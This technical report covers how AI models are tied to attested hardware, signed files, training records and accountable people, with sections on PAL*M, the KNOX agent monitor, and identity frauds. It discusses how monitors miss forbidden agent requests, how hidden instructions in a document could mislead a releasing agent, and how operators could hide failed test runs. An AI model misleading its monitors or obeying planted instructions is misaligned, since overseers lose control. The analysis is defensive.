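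The draft has no built-in way to cancel an endorsement before it expires. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but Intel's tool for producing endorsements defaults to five years. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that an operator could remove an endorsed machine from its building and still pass the check until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Under Intel's default, the machine could keep passing for almost five years.

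A factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, so its owner needs a new endorsement. This could help an honest owner recover after a theft, because forged reports would still carry the old identity. But a verifier would have to ask the provider which endorsements are current, since the old one remains correctly signed. POE is also at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel announced the first version of the tool, which can extract the identities that go into endorsements.

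### Inspections and seals

Some verifiers have begun sending people to check machines. An alliance that also uses the name Proof of Cloud arranges for witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls particular machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a verification session in which participants used prepared scripts, sent random challenges and checked the responses as they arrived. The participants planned to add a sixth machine within weeks.

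Witnesses must examine every processor, so the method is hard to extend to a large data centre. The alliance has also planned a level based on DCEA and another with continuous monitoring, but the Ritual engineer found that only the level using human witnesses was in operation.

An inspection can produce an allowlist of the only machines whose reports a verifier will accept. The verifier will then reject any report that a stranger forges with a key stolen from an unlisted server. But T's own servers would be on the list, and T could open one to steal its key after the witnesses had left.

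A tamper-evident enclosure could reveal tampering that happens between visits. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that an independent authority could vouch for servers on a company's own premises by combining attestation with such enclosures and records from intrusion sensors, but they have not tested this. They compare the idea with Apple's hardware-integrity programme for its own AI servers, though Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that outsiders cannot independently verify Apple's programme.

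A seal is evidence only up to the last time someone checked it. Suppose an inspector finds the seal intact in March and broken in June. Reports she received before the March visit remain credible, but she can no longer rely on those from March to June, because T could have copied the key at any time in that period. The server would need a new key and a new inspection, not just a new seal. More frequent visits would shorten the period in doubt, and a sensor that immediately reports an opening could shorten it further, if T cannot disable the sensor.

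### Stronger memory encryption

A more lasting defence would be servers that resist this kind of attack even when the attacker owns them. Processors could help by encrypting the same data differently each time they write it to memory, so that an observer cannot recognise repeats. They could also detect when someone changes the contents of memory or restores an old copy.

Intel's earlier protection for personal computers had stronger safeguards, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped some of those safeguards so that servers could protect up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. They call for more research into encryption that is both strong and practical at that size.

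The two improvements protect against different attacks. TEE.fail only had to observe memory, so replay protection alone would not have stopped it. Either improvement would require new chips, because an update cannot change the encryption in existing processors. T's present servers would remain vulnerable for as long as they were in use.

### Evidence from more than one company

DCEA requires signatures from both a chip maker and a cloud provider, so that one stolen key is not enough. Phala, which provides software for running protected workloads, already uses a version of this idea by combining Intel's attestation with a report from a virtual TPM that Google manages.

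A second signature is most valuable when an attacker has to obtain it separately. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing a given company's key. If thefts from two companies are independent, the chance of stealing both keys is 0.01%. But if both keys are in the same server and its owner can extract them in one afternoon, that chance could be close to 1%. The Google-managed virtual TPM is less exposed to this problem because a customer who rents the machine has no physical access to either key.

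The CPU and GPU reports also need to be securely linked. Otherwise, an attacker can substitute a report from another computer, as TEE.fail did with a GPU report. In a stronger design, the GPU would sign a statement identifying the CPU at the other end of its encrypted session. The verifier could then compare that identity with the one in the CPU's own report, and the two would not match if the GPU were in a different computer.

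## How is a model file tied to the hardware that trained or runs it?

A genuine server in a known building could be running any model. To tie the server to team T's model, a verifier first has to decide what counts as that model, because T's customers may compress, retrain and rename it.

### Names, digests and lineages

A name is the loosest way to identify a model, because its publisher can put new weights under an old name and a stranger can upload something else under the publisher's name. A digest, which is a hash of the file's contents, is the strictest. A lineage falls between the two and is a chain of signed links from a file back to the models it came from.

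Many users alter a model before they run it. Some quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, takes up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would take up about 4 at 4 bits. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. Quantising and fine-tuning, like any other change, give the model a new digest. Digests of similar files look unrelated, so nobody can tell from two digests that one model came from the other.

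Someone therefore has to sign a statement that links them:

link = Sign(*sk*, [H(parent), H(child), operation, settings, H(data)])

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes T's model and a hosting company then quantises the result. To trace the quantised model to T, a clinic that rents it needs the hosting company's signed link to the hospital's version and the hospital's signed link to T's model. If the hospital never signed its link, the clinic can't do this, even if T signed the original.

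The hosting company could also falsely name T's model as the parent of an unrelated one. If the clinic has both files, it may be able to repeat the quantisation and compare digests. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it involves the same kind of randomness as the original training.

Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small extra file called an adapter. The weights still have T's digest, but the model behaves differently once someone loads the adapter. A complete record has to cover the adapter and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model works with.

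### One signature for many files

A released model is usually a folder of weight files, tokenizer files and settings. The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, publishes a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) that covers the whole folder with one signature. The documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the project's software, describes the signed statement as a list of file paths and digests:

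manifest = [(path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))]

A verifier checks the signature and the digest of each file. It should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because an extra adapter would not change the digests of the listed files. For a model with many files, T's digest *h* can be the digest of the whole manifest.

The signature is stored in a separate file beside the model, so signing doesn't require repackaging the weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes three layers in this file. The innermost is a statement in in-toto, a general format for making claims about files. A signing envelope holds the statement and its signature, and the envelope is inside a bundle in the format of Sigstore, an open-source signing project.

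OMS accepts a company's own certificates, self-signed certificates, bare keys or "keyless" signing, in which the signer logs in to an account instead of managing a long-lived key. With keyless signing, the user has to specify whose signature to expect, because they would learn very little from a valid signature by an unknown account. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes the claimed identity and the login provider as inputs.

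### How the model was made, and from what

A manifest shows that T signed these files, but a provenance record is needed to show how T made them. For these records, many software companies use Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for linking a finished program to its source code. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply SLSA to AI. Training produces weights from datasets as well as the code and settings used in an ordinary software build, so the record also has to track the datasets and how developers cleaned, labelled or combined them.

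An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for software, now have extensions for datasets and models. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which developers sign each dataset, piece of code, settings file and set of weights, and link them to each other.

| Record | What it contains | What a buyer can learn |
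|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest (OMS) | Every file and its digest | Whether these are the files T signed |
| Provenance record (SLSA) | Inputs, settings and process | How T says it made them |
| AI bill of materials | Datasets, code, libraries, licences | What T says went into them |

If researchers find a flaw in a software library, a company can follow these links from the library to the training code and then to every model the code produced. Safronov and colleagues say SPDX and CycloneDX can list flaws in individual components but don't connect them to the resulting models in this way.

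Their comparison favours their own format and makes the alternatives sound weaker than they are. SPDX and CycloneDX can both store digests, and developers can sign the whole document. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the model-signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean notes that a manifest, a provenance record and a bill of materials can all be in-toto statements in Sigstore bundles. T could use the same signing tools for all three.

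TAIBOM can detect data poisoning only when someone plants the harmful examples after T has signed the dataset.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure" in their system, and they have not yet worked out how to withdraw the signatures that depend on a dataset later found to have a problem. Large datasets also take a long time to hash. In a test described below, a program hashed 15 gigabytes of weights in about 27 seconds. At that speed, one program would need about three weeks to hash a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data, but then an attacker who knows which blocks are in the sample can change the others without being detected.

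### Who signs models today

Developers have been able to sign their models for years but often haven't. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Hugging Face, a public model hub, let developers sign uploads with their own keys. Few did, probably because managing the keys took effort and signing slowed the upload.

Newer systems automate more of the signing process. Nvidia says its publishing process now includes signing every version of the models it hosts in its NGC Catalog, using the OMS format. OpenSSF says Google's Kaggle has also integrated OMS, but describes the feature that signs models during upload as a prototype. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, sets out maturity levels for companies that adopt signing.

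Signing a model at upload is convenient, but an intruder may already have altered the weights by then. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF, recommends signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use.

A user who verifies every download still learns nothing about a model running on someone else's server. In a proposal to the IETF that is not a standard, Sharif writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

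### Putting the digest into the attestation

A server can supply the missing evidence if its attestation includes a digest of the weights. On an Intel server with an H100, the steps are roughly these:

1. The CPU measures the virtual machine as it starts. The measurements include the program that will load the model.
2. The program checks the GPU's attestation and communicates with it over an encrypted session.
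3. The program copies the weights into protected memory and hashes the copy.
4. It puts the digest and the verifier's nonce into the attestation's user-data field, a space for any data that the software wants signed. Intel calls this field REPORTDATA.
5. Intel's attestation system signs the user data together with the virtual machine's measurements.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the measurements and the nonce. It then compares the digest of the weights with T's signed manifest.

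The user-data field is small, so a program with several values to report can hash them together:

user data = H(nonce, H(weights), H(GPU report))

The server sends the separate values alongside the signed report, and the verifier repeats the calculation.

The order in step 3 matters. If the program hashed the file on disk and then read it again to load it, T could replace the file between the two reads.

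Intel's system signs whatever the program puts in the field, so a dishonest program could report the digest of T's model while running a different one. The digest is credible only if the verifier recognises the program from its measurement and knows that the program hashes the model it loads. If T wrote the program, someone independent of T has to read the source code and confirm that it produces that measurement.

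### Weights that arrive after start-up

A server usually loads the weights from a disk or over a network after start-up, so an ordinary attestation report does not cover them. Sokolov notes that measuring the model takes extra engineering, which not every operator does. A customer told that a model runs on an "attested server" should therefore ask whether the attestation covers the weights.

Hashing the weights closes this gap only at the moment of loading, because the program could later load an adapter or replace the weights. The measured program must either block such changes or record each one in a measurement register that the next report covers.

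### PAL\*M: attesting what happened to a model

The same method can cover the steps that created the model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests data preparation, training, fine-tuning, quantisation, benchmarking, single replies and whole chat sessions. For each operation, a measured program hashes the inputs, does the work, hashes the outputs and puts the results in the user-data field with the operation's name and a challenge.

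For quantisation or fine-tuning, the inputs include the parent model and the output is the child, so the report provides hardware-backed evidence that the child came from the parent. The hosting company in the earlier example could no longer name an unrelated model as the parent, because the measured program would have to load the parent and compute the child from it. A verifier can chain these reports by checking that the output digest of one appears as an input digest of the next.

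Large datasets made this difficult. They often stay on a disk outside the protected memory, and training software reads their records in random order. An ordinary digest depends on the order, so each run would give a different digest. If the dataset were hashed before training, a dishonest owner could change it after the hash was computed.

Chantasantitam and colleagues solve the problem with a multiset hash, which turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers modulo a large prime *q*:

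MSH = *g*(*d*₁, 1) × *g*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *g*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *d*ᵢ is record number *i* and *g* is a function that turns a record and its number into one large value. The program updates the product each time it reads a record. For example, if the prime is 11 and three records give the values 3, 5 and 7, the result is 105 mod 11 = 6, whatever order the program reads them in. If someone changes the third record so that its value is 8, the result becomes 120 mod 11 = 10. The real prime has 2,048 bits, which makes it infeasible to find a false dataset with the same result.

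Including the record's number prevents a hostile disk from swapping records unnoticed, because a swap changes the product. Without the number, the disk could return record 9 when the program asks for record 5, and vice versa. The dataset would be complete, but the owner would have controlled the order, which can affect what the model learns. The method works only when the program reads every record exactly once. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a different structure that needs more work for each record.

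The PAL\*M paper reports tests on an Intel server with one H100. The table shows the time PAL\*M added as a share of the running time without it, calculated from the paper's measurements.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data in memory | 401.6 min | 401.7 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
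| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session with 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Single reply, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Computing statistics on a dataset on disk | 332 min | 577 min | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues claim an overhead below 11% for common operations. But they calculate their published percentages by dividing the added time by the new total time, which makes the slowdown look smaller. Even calculated that way, the overhead is slightly above 11% for the benchmark test and the chat session. The comparison also starts from a server that already runs in protected mode, so it leaves out the overhead of that mode.

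Most of the extra time for a single reply went on hashing the 15-gigabyte model. That took 27 seconds, and a service that hashes the model once can spread the cost over many replies. In the chat session, it came to about half a second per prompt. The multiset hash is harder to make cheap because it takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record whatever the program does with the record. For the dataset of 74 million records, shared among eight processor cores, this adds up to:

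74,000,000 × 0.0025 seconds ÷ 8 ≈ 6.4 hours

Some of the hashing overlapped with other work, so the run took only about four hours longer. A version based on different mathematics cut the hashing time by 47%, but its speed varies with the data, which could reveal information about a private dataset.

GPT-2 has 124 million weights, far fewer than a modern large model, and trained on a single GPU. A run on T's 64 accelerators would involve at least eight servers, each reading part of the dataset. The servers' multiset hashes could be multiplied together, but Chantasantitam and colleagues leave open how a verifier should handle a server that cheats. PAL\*M therefore can't yet show that T's model came from the 64 listed chips.

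### KNOX: attesting what a model did

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses similar hardware to record the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, where authorities observe an AI system before its release.

One model plans which tools the task requires, and KNOX turns the plan into a policy. A second model carries out the task, and a monitor blocks any tool request that doesn't match the policy. For each reply from a model, KNOX signs a digest of the weights, the input and the output, together with the GPU's evidence, so a verifier can check that nobody substituted a different model during the task.

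Each event in the run, such as a tool call or a blocked request, becomes an entry in a chain:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, H(entry *i*))

Each value depends on the one before it, so removing, changing or reordering an entry changes the final value. KNOX puts the final value in the user-data field along with a digest of how the entries branch when several agents work at once. One hardware signature, which takes about 4 milliseconds, then covers the whole run.

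In tests with three open-weight models and simulated tools that returned placeholder answers, the monitor blocked every tool call outside the plan. It stopped only 74% of forbidden requests to the operating system, because some came from inside a tool, where the monitor could not detect them. Adding restrictions in the operating system raised this to 100%.

These restrictions have the same weakness as weights loaded after start-up. KNOX also installs them after start-up, separately for each task, and the hardware signature does not directly cover them. A verifier can confirm what the policy required but not that the server installed the restrictions. Duddu and colleagues propose recording them in a measurement register, which would let a verifier check that they were installed.

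KNOX adds less than 1% to the running time, but that figure excludes the overhead of protected mode and the time needed to hash the weights. If hashing took 27 seconds, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B in the PAL\*M test, it would take longer than many of KNOX's shorter tasks. The figure therefore applies to a server that hashes its models once and then runs many tasks.

Both systems assume that attackers lack physical access. But T owns its servers, so it could use an attack like TEE.fail to sign a false report with any digest it liked. Duddu and colleagues concede that KNOX's guarantees would apply only after manufacturers have built defences against such attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Their proof treats the virtual machine and its GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover the borrowed GPU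 report that the TEE.fail researchers used.

### Proving the computation without the machine

A zero-knowledge proof offers a way to check a model's reply without trusting the hardware. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. T first publishes a commitment *C*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. When a customer sends the input *x* and receives the reply *y*, T attaches a proof of this statement:

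there are weights *w* such that Commit(*w*) = *C* and Model(*w*, *x*) = *y*

The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. A stolen attestation key would not help T forge it, because the proof depends on mathematics, not on a chip maker's signature. The customer still needs evidence that *C* refers to the model in T's manifest. Otherwise, T could produce a valid proof for a cheaper model's output.

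Such a proof does not show where the computation took place. T could run the model on its own accelerators, on smuggled ones or in a rented data centre, and the proofs would be equally valid. This may not matter to a customer who only wants the promised model, but a zero-knowledge proof would not verify the claim about 64 chips at facility F, which depends on what hardware was used and where.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Researchers have produced zero-knowledge proofs for language-model replies and fine-tuning, but Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the computing overhead as high, citing about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. PAL\*M added under 6% overhead to a complete training run, but it works only for a verifier who accepts Intel's and Nvidia's keys.

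Sokolov regards attestations and proofs as compatible because they fail in different ways. An attestation fails if someone steals a key or compromises the measured software, neither of which affects the mathematics of a proof. A verifier with the resources for both would use the proof to check the calculation and the attestation to identify the machine.

An attested record also doesn't let a third party reproduce the reply. Language models often choose words partly at random, so the same weights and input can produce different replies. According to Sokolov, to make its replies reproducible, a server would also have to record its settings and the state of its random-number generator. Even then, a different GPU might round numbers differently and produce another reply.

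### What the digests leave open

If T attests its whole training run with perfect hardware, the record proves which bytes went in and which came out. The record may also include T's claim that it had a licence for the data, but the hardware confirms only that T entered the claim. A court would still need the contract with the data's owner, and perhaps a copy of the dataset to compare with the digest.

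The record also cannot rule out a backdoor in the weights. KNOX avoids this problem by assuming that its models come from trusted public sources, which is a large assumption for a system meant to examine new models.

An attested judgement can also be wrong. KNOX uses a language model as a judge to decide whether an agent's disclosures comply with privacy law. When Gemma-3-12B, one of the three models tested, acted as the agent, the judge blocked only 81.8% of the disclosures that broke the rules. For the other 18.2%, KNOX would have signed evidence that accurately recorded the judge's wrong verdict.

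Completeness is the hardest property to establish, because a verifier can't learn about other runs from the record of one. T could train ten models and attest only the one it wants to show. It could also repeat a benchmark test and publish the best result. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier issue nonces that expire, which limits how long T can keep trying. But if a nonce is valid for an hour and the test takes nine minutes, one server can run the test six times. Suppose T's scores vary randomly around 70 with a standard deviation of one point. T could then publish the best of six scores, which would average about 71.3, with a valid attestation.

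KNOX has a similar problem because its chain reveals a missing entry within a run but does not count the runs. If the server crashes or its operator shuts it down, the run and any evidence from it are lost. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could approve an agent if the monitor blocked only a small share of its actions. An operator who could see that a test was going badly, for instance from the agent's outside network traffic, could switch off the server and start again. The regulator could make this harder by numbering every test in advance and counting each missing result as a failure.

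## How is a person tied to a model or machine record, and how do impostors get in?

A valid signature on team T's model manifest identifies only the key that signed it. Four more links connect that key to a person whom T, a buyer or a court can hold responsible.

| Tie | What has to be true | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human to legal identity | The engineer T hired is the person named on her documents | Remote workers took jobs under borrowed names |
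| Human to account | Only she can log in to her account | A software maintainer typed his login details into a fake page |
| Account to key | Whoever signs under the account's name is its rightful holder | Strangers could re-register abandoned publisher names |
| Key to role | T had good reason to let this key release models | An invented maintainer earned the right to publish a widely used tool |

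Any of these ties can break without making the signature invalid.

### Checking a person and checking a login

Identity proofing establishes that an online user is a particular real person. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover the employees, contractors and private individuals who use US government systems, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), who wrote the volume on proofing, describe three steps:

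1. Resolution: the identity provider collects enough documents and details to single out one person among the people it serves.
2. Validation: it checks that the documents are genuine and that the details match reliable records.
3. Verification: it checks that the applicant is the rightful owner of the documents, for example by comparing her face with the photograph.

NIST sets three levels of assurance. Level 1 should stop automated sign-ups and made-up identities. Level 2 requires more evidence and should also stop basic forgery and the use of stolen documents, but the applicant can do everything remotely. Level 3 requires a session at a site the provider controls, with a trained agent who is either in the room or connected to a kiosk by video. The provider takes a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint, and an agent in the room must look for putty or glue. The provider keeps the sample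 so it can later check that the person collecting the login device is the one who passed.

Resolution covers only the people whom one provider serves. Two employers with different providers could each enrol the same stolen name without noticing.

A companion volume defines three levels of login security. At the lowest level, a password can be enough. The middle level requires two different factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. The highest level requires a private key that nobody can export from its device and a login that resists phishing (luring users to a fake login page).

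A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, can meet the highest level. It holds a separate key pair for each website and signs the site's nonce together with the address the browser is visiting:

response = Sign(*sk*, H(nonce, site address))

If a fake page passes on the real site's nonce, the response contains the fake page's address and the real site rejects it. A one-time code lacks this protection because the user can type it into any page. Many security keys also require a touch, which shows that someone was beside the device but not who.

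T needs both kinds of check. A thief could use an honest engineer's account if its password is weak, even if proofing was careful. If proofing was careless, an impostor could get their own account, and a hardware key would only keep other people out of it.

### Signing with a key that lasts ten minutes

A company that signs with a long-lived key has to guard it for years. Sigstore's "keyless" signing still uses a key but discards it almost immediately:

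1. The signing program creates a new key pair on the engineer's computer.
2. She logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or GitHub, which returns a signed token stating the account's address.
3. The program sends the token and the new public key to Sigstore's certification authority and proves that it holds the private key. The authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for ten minutes.
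4. The program signs the digest of the manifest.
5. It submits the signature and certificate to a public log, and a trusted timestamp records when the signature existed.
6. It deletes the private key.

A buyer who checks the signature a year later will find that the certificate has expired. The signature still counts if it existed while the certificate was valid:

issue time ≤ timestamp ≤ issue time + 10 minutes

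The log is a tree of hashes with a single digest at the top. To show that the log contains T's entry, its operator supplies one digest per level, or about 30 digests (less than a kilobyte) for a billion entries. Deleting or changing an old entry would change the top digest, so anyone who had saved an earlier one could detect it.

Suppose the record shows that the account releases@t.example signed digest *h* at 14:06. If the login provider and Sigstore's authority were honest, this proves that someone could log in to that account shortly before then. It does not show whether the signer was the engineer, a colleague at her unlocked laptop, a thief with her password, or a program she had left running.

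### Workers hired under borrowed names

From about 2021 to October 2024, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped overseas workers for North Korea get jobs at more than 100 US companies, using the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans. Both men pleaded guilty, and in April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison sentences of 108 and 92 months. Employers had sent laptops to addresses they believed were their new employees' homes. At least five US helpers kept hundreds of these laptops in their houses and attached devices that let the workers control them from abroad.

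One overseas member of the scheme gained access to files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included export-controlled technical data.

The arrangement works like a relay with a person in place of a chip. The laptop is genuine, it connects from a US home and the login details are correct, so the laptop could pass a check of its certificate and software. A hardware security key would not solve the problem, because the helper in the house could touch it.

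In another case, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, was sentenced to 60 months for selling stolen US identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* describes a scheme whose participants stole 68 identities and defrauded 309 US businesses. That is more than four businesses per identity, so some identities were probably used at several employers, which could not see each other's records.

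Prosecutions have not ended the practice. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced charges over an alleged scheme that affected more than 70 companies. The Korea Times' *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026) reports that the authorities seized 187 computers and the FBI went to more than 40 homes in Texas. If all the computers came from those homes, the average was under five per home. Volz's *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying it found about two new cases a day in September. CrowdStrike sells detection services, but it also worked with the FBI on the operation.

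The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) confirms that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each. They also pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities and give fingerprints. Some workers pass the job to cheaper freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria. One employee record could therefore involve an American who lent a name, another who hosts the laptop, a North Korean who collects the salary and a freelancer who writes the code.

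In-person checks make this harder and more expensive. *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments, recommends in-person interviews but warns that some workers send stand-ins to meet employers in person. Level 3 proofing should catch a stand-in with somebody else's passport, but not an American who attends with his own passport and then lets a stranger do the work. To catch him, the employer has to keep checking who does the work after hiring him.

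The FBI recommends "identity in depth", which combines weak signals such as remote-control software and frequent changes of bank account. One signal is rarely enough. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a check flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest applicants. It would flag 18 impostors and about 200 honest people, so only 8% of the flags would be correct. If a second, independent check were equally accurate, both would flag about 16 impostors and four honest people:

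16 / (16 + 4) = 80%

An honest employee who travels a lot may trigger several of these signals at once. The FBI warns that aggressive screening could harm legitimate staff. Blocking names associated with past schemes could also punish people whose identities the schemes stole.

### A stolen account

In September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintained several popular packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, received a fake npm email with instructions to update his two-factor login. He followed the link to a fake site, which collected his password and a one-time code. The attackers then used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages with a combined total of more than two billion downloads a week. They had added code meant to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Junon publicly confirmed the compromise. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours.

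Junon was a real person with a real role, but for a short time someone else could act as him through his account. His second factor did not prevent this because it was a code he could type into a fake page. A hardware security key would have tied the login to npm's real address.

Someone who stole the login that T's engineer uses for keyless signing could get a genuine certificate and sign altered weights. Short-lived keys limit the damage from a stolen key, but not from a stolen account that can request new ones. T can reduce this risk by requiring the hardware key again at signing, so that a copied logged-in browser session isn't enough to sign.

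### An abandoned name

Many programs fetch models from Hugging Face by the publisher's name followed by the model's name. When a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, showed what a new owner of the name could do.

The two researchers looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered after the publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name. They could do this by opening an account, without stealing a password. When they deployed the models, code inside the models gave them access to the environment where the models ran. They then removed the harmful code.

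They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names. The hardest cases to notice were those in which a publisher had moved its models to a new account and then deleted the old one. Hugging Face redirected requests for the old name to the new account, so programs kept working. If a stranger registered the old name, the redirect would stop and the same programs would fetch the stranger's model, with no interruption to warn their users.

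Keyless signing would not necessarily help, because if the certificate contained only the publisher's name, the name's new owner could log in and get a valid certificate. The certificate should therefore include an account number that the provider never reassigns. If the publisher had instead used a long-lived key, a buyer who had saved the public key would notice that the new owner signed with a different one.

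Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting one exact version by its commit identifier, a hash that the new owner's files would not match. Users can also keep their own copy, so nothing changes if the publisher leaves. But they don't get security fixes until someone reviews and pins a newer version.

After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocking their deployment. A daily scan can leave a gap of up to a day, and it may miss a name that a stranger has already registered. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

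### An invented maintainer

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, investigated why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The backdoor's author had published under the name Jia Tan.

Jia Tan started sending useful patches in 2021. Other accounts, which also appear to have been fake, pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer, later published releases, and put the backdoor into two of them in early 2024. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

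Jia Tan signed the releases with their own key and had the project's permission to make them, so no account was stolen. The weak tie was between the key and the role, because the project gave that permission on the basis of about two years of good work by someone nobody had met. Part of the malicious build code was in the release archives but not in the public source repository, so someone who reviewed only the repository would have missed it.

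In-person proofing would have forced someone to appear, but it would also exclude volunteers who can't travel or don't want to give a stranger their fingerprints, and a state could still send an agent with a genuine passport. A small volunteer project would be better protected if an independent system built the release from the public source, so that no maintainer could add anything afterwards. T can't fully copy this defence, because a second training run would not reproduce the same weights.

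### When software signs for a person

Suppose T's engineer asks an AI agent to test the finished model and release it if the tests pass. The agent uses her login, so the log contains her address. The entry would look the same whether she had checked everything herself, the agent had misread a result, or hidden instructions in a document had misled the agent.

The engineer could instead give the agent its own key and sign a limited permission for it:

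delegation = Sign(*sk*ₑ, [*pk*ₐ, task, limits, expiry])

release = Sign(*sk*ₐ, [H(manifest), H(delegation)])

Here *sk*ₑ is her private key, and *sk*ₐ and *pk*ₐ are the agent's private and public keys. A verifier can see that the agent signed, who authorised it and whether the release was within the limits. If the agent passes part of the task to another agent, it signs another delegation with limits no wider than its own. The records do not show whether the engineer understood what she was authorising.

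NIST's identity-proofing rules don't cover AI agents, because Temoshok and colleagues define a person as a natural person, excluding organisations and software. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) try to fill this gap with a taxonomy of machine identities, which include agents, automated accounts and access tokens. They list 37 kinds of risk in eight groups and propose a six-part framework covering the life cycle of an identity, authentication, access, accountability, the supply chain, and conflicts between national laws.

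Two of the ideas they describe would make T's record clearer. Agents would get access when a task needs it and lose it when the task is done, so an idle agent would have no credentials to steal. Each delegation between agents would also become a separate, cryptographically verifiable entry. Kurtz and Krawiecka say that agents now rarely verify these delegations cryptographically and that organisations rarely make anyone clearly responsible for them.

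The paper is a preprint, and its taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often each risk causes harm. Its estimates of the ratio of machine to human identities range from 80 to 1 to 144 to 1. It attributes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage to an "ungoverned automated agent", but the cause was a faulty update to security software, and no AI agent or stolen credential was involved. The case for recording delegations holds without that example, because two very different events can leave the same entry in a log.

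### Requiring more than one person

If one engineer can release a model alone, T depends on her honesty and on the security of her account. T could instead require several people to approve each release. Suppose that each signer has a 1% chance of being dishonest or having a compromised account, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when T needs a signature. If these events are independent:

| Rule | Chance that attackers can sign | Chance that T cannot sign when needed |
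|---|---|---|
| One signer | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Letting any one of three people sign alone is convenient but triples the risk compared with having a single signer. Requiring any two of the three to sign together reduces that tripled risk to about a hundredth.

T can enforce the rule by asking for two ordinary signatures or by using a threshold signature. In a threshold scheme, each person holds a share of one private key. For a two-of-three rule, the shares can be points on a line whose value at zero is the secret *s*:

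*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* mod *q*

With *s* = 7, *a* = 3 and *q* = 11, the shares at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 2 and 5. One share reveals nothing about *s*, because a line through one point can have any value at *x* = 0. Any two shares determine *s*. The first two, for example, give 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 mod 11. Real schemes use much larger numbers, and each person uses their share to compute part of the signature, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

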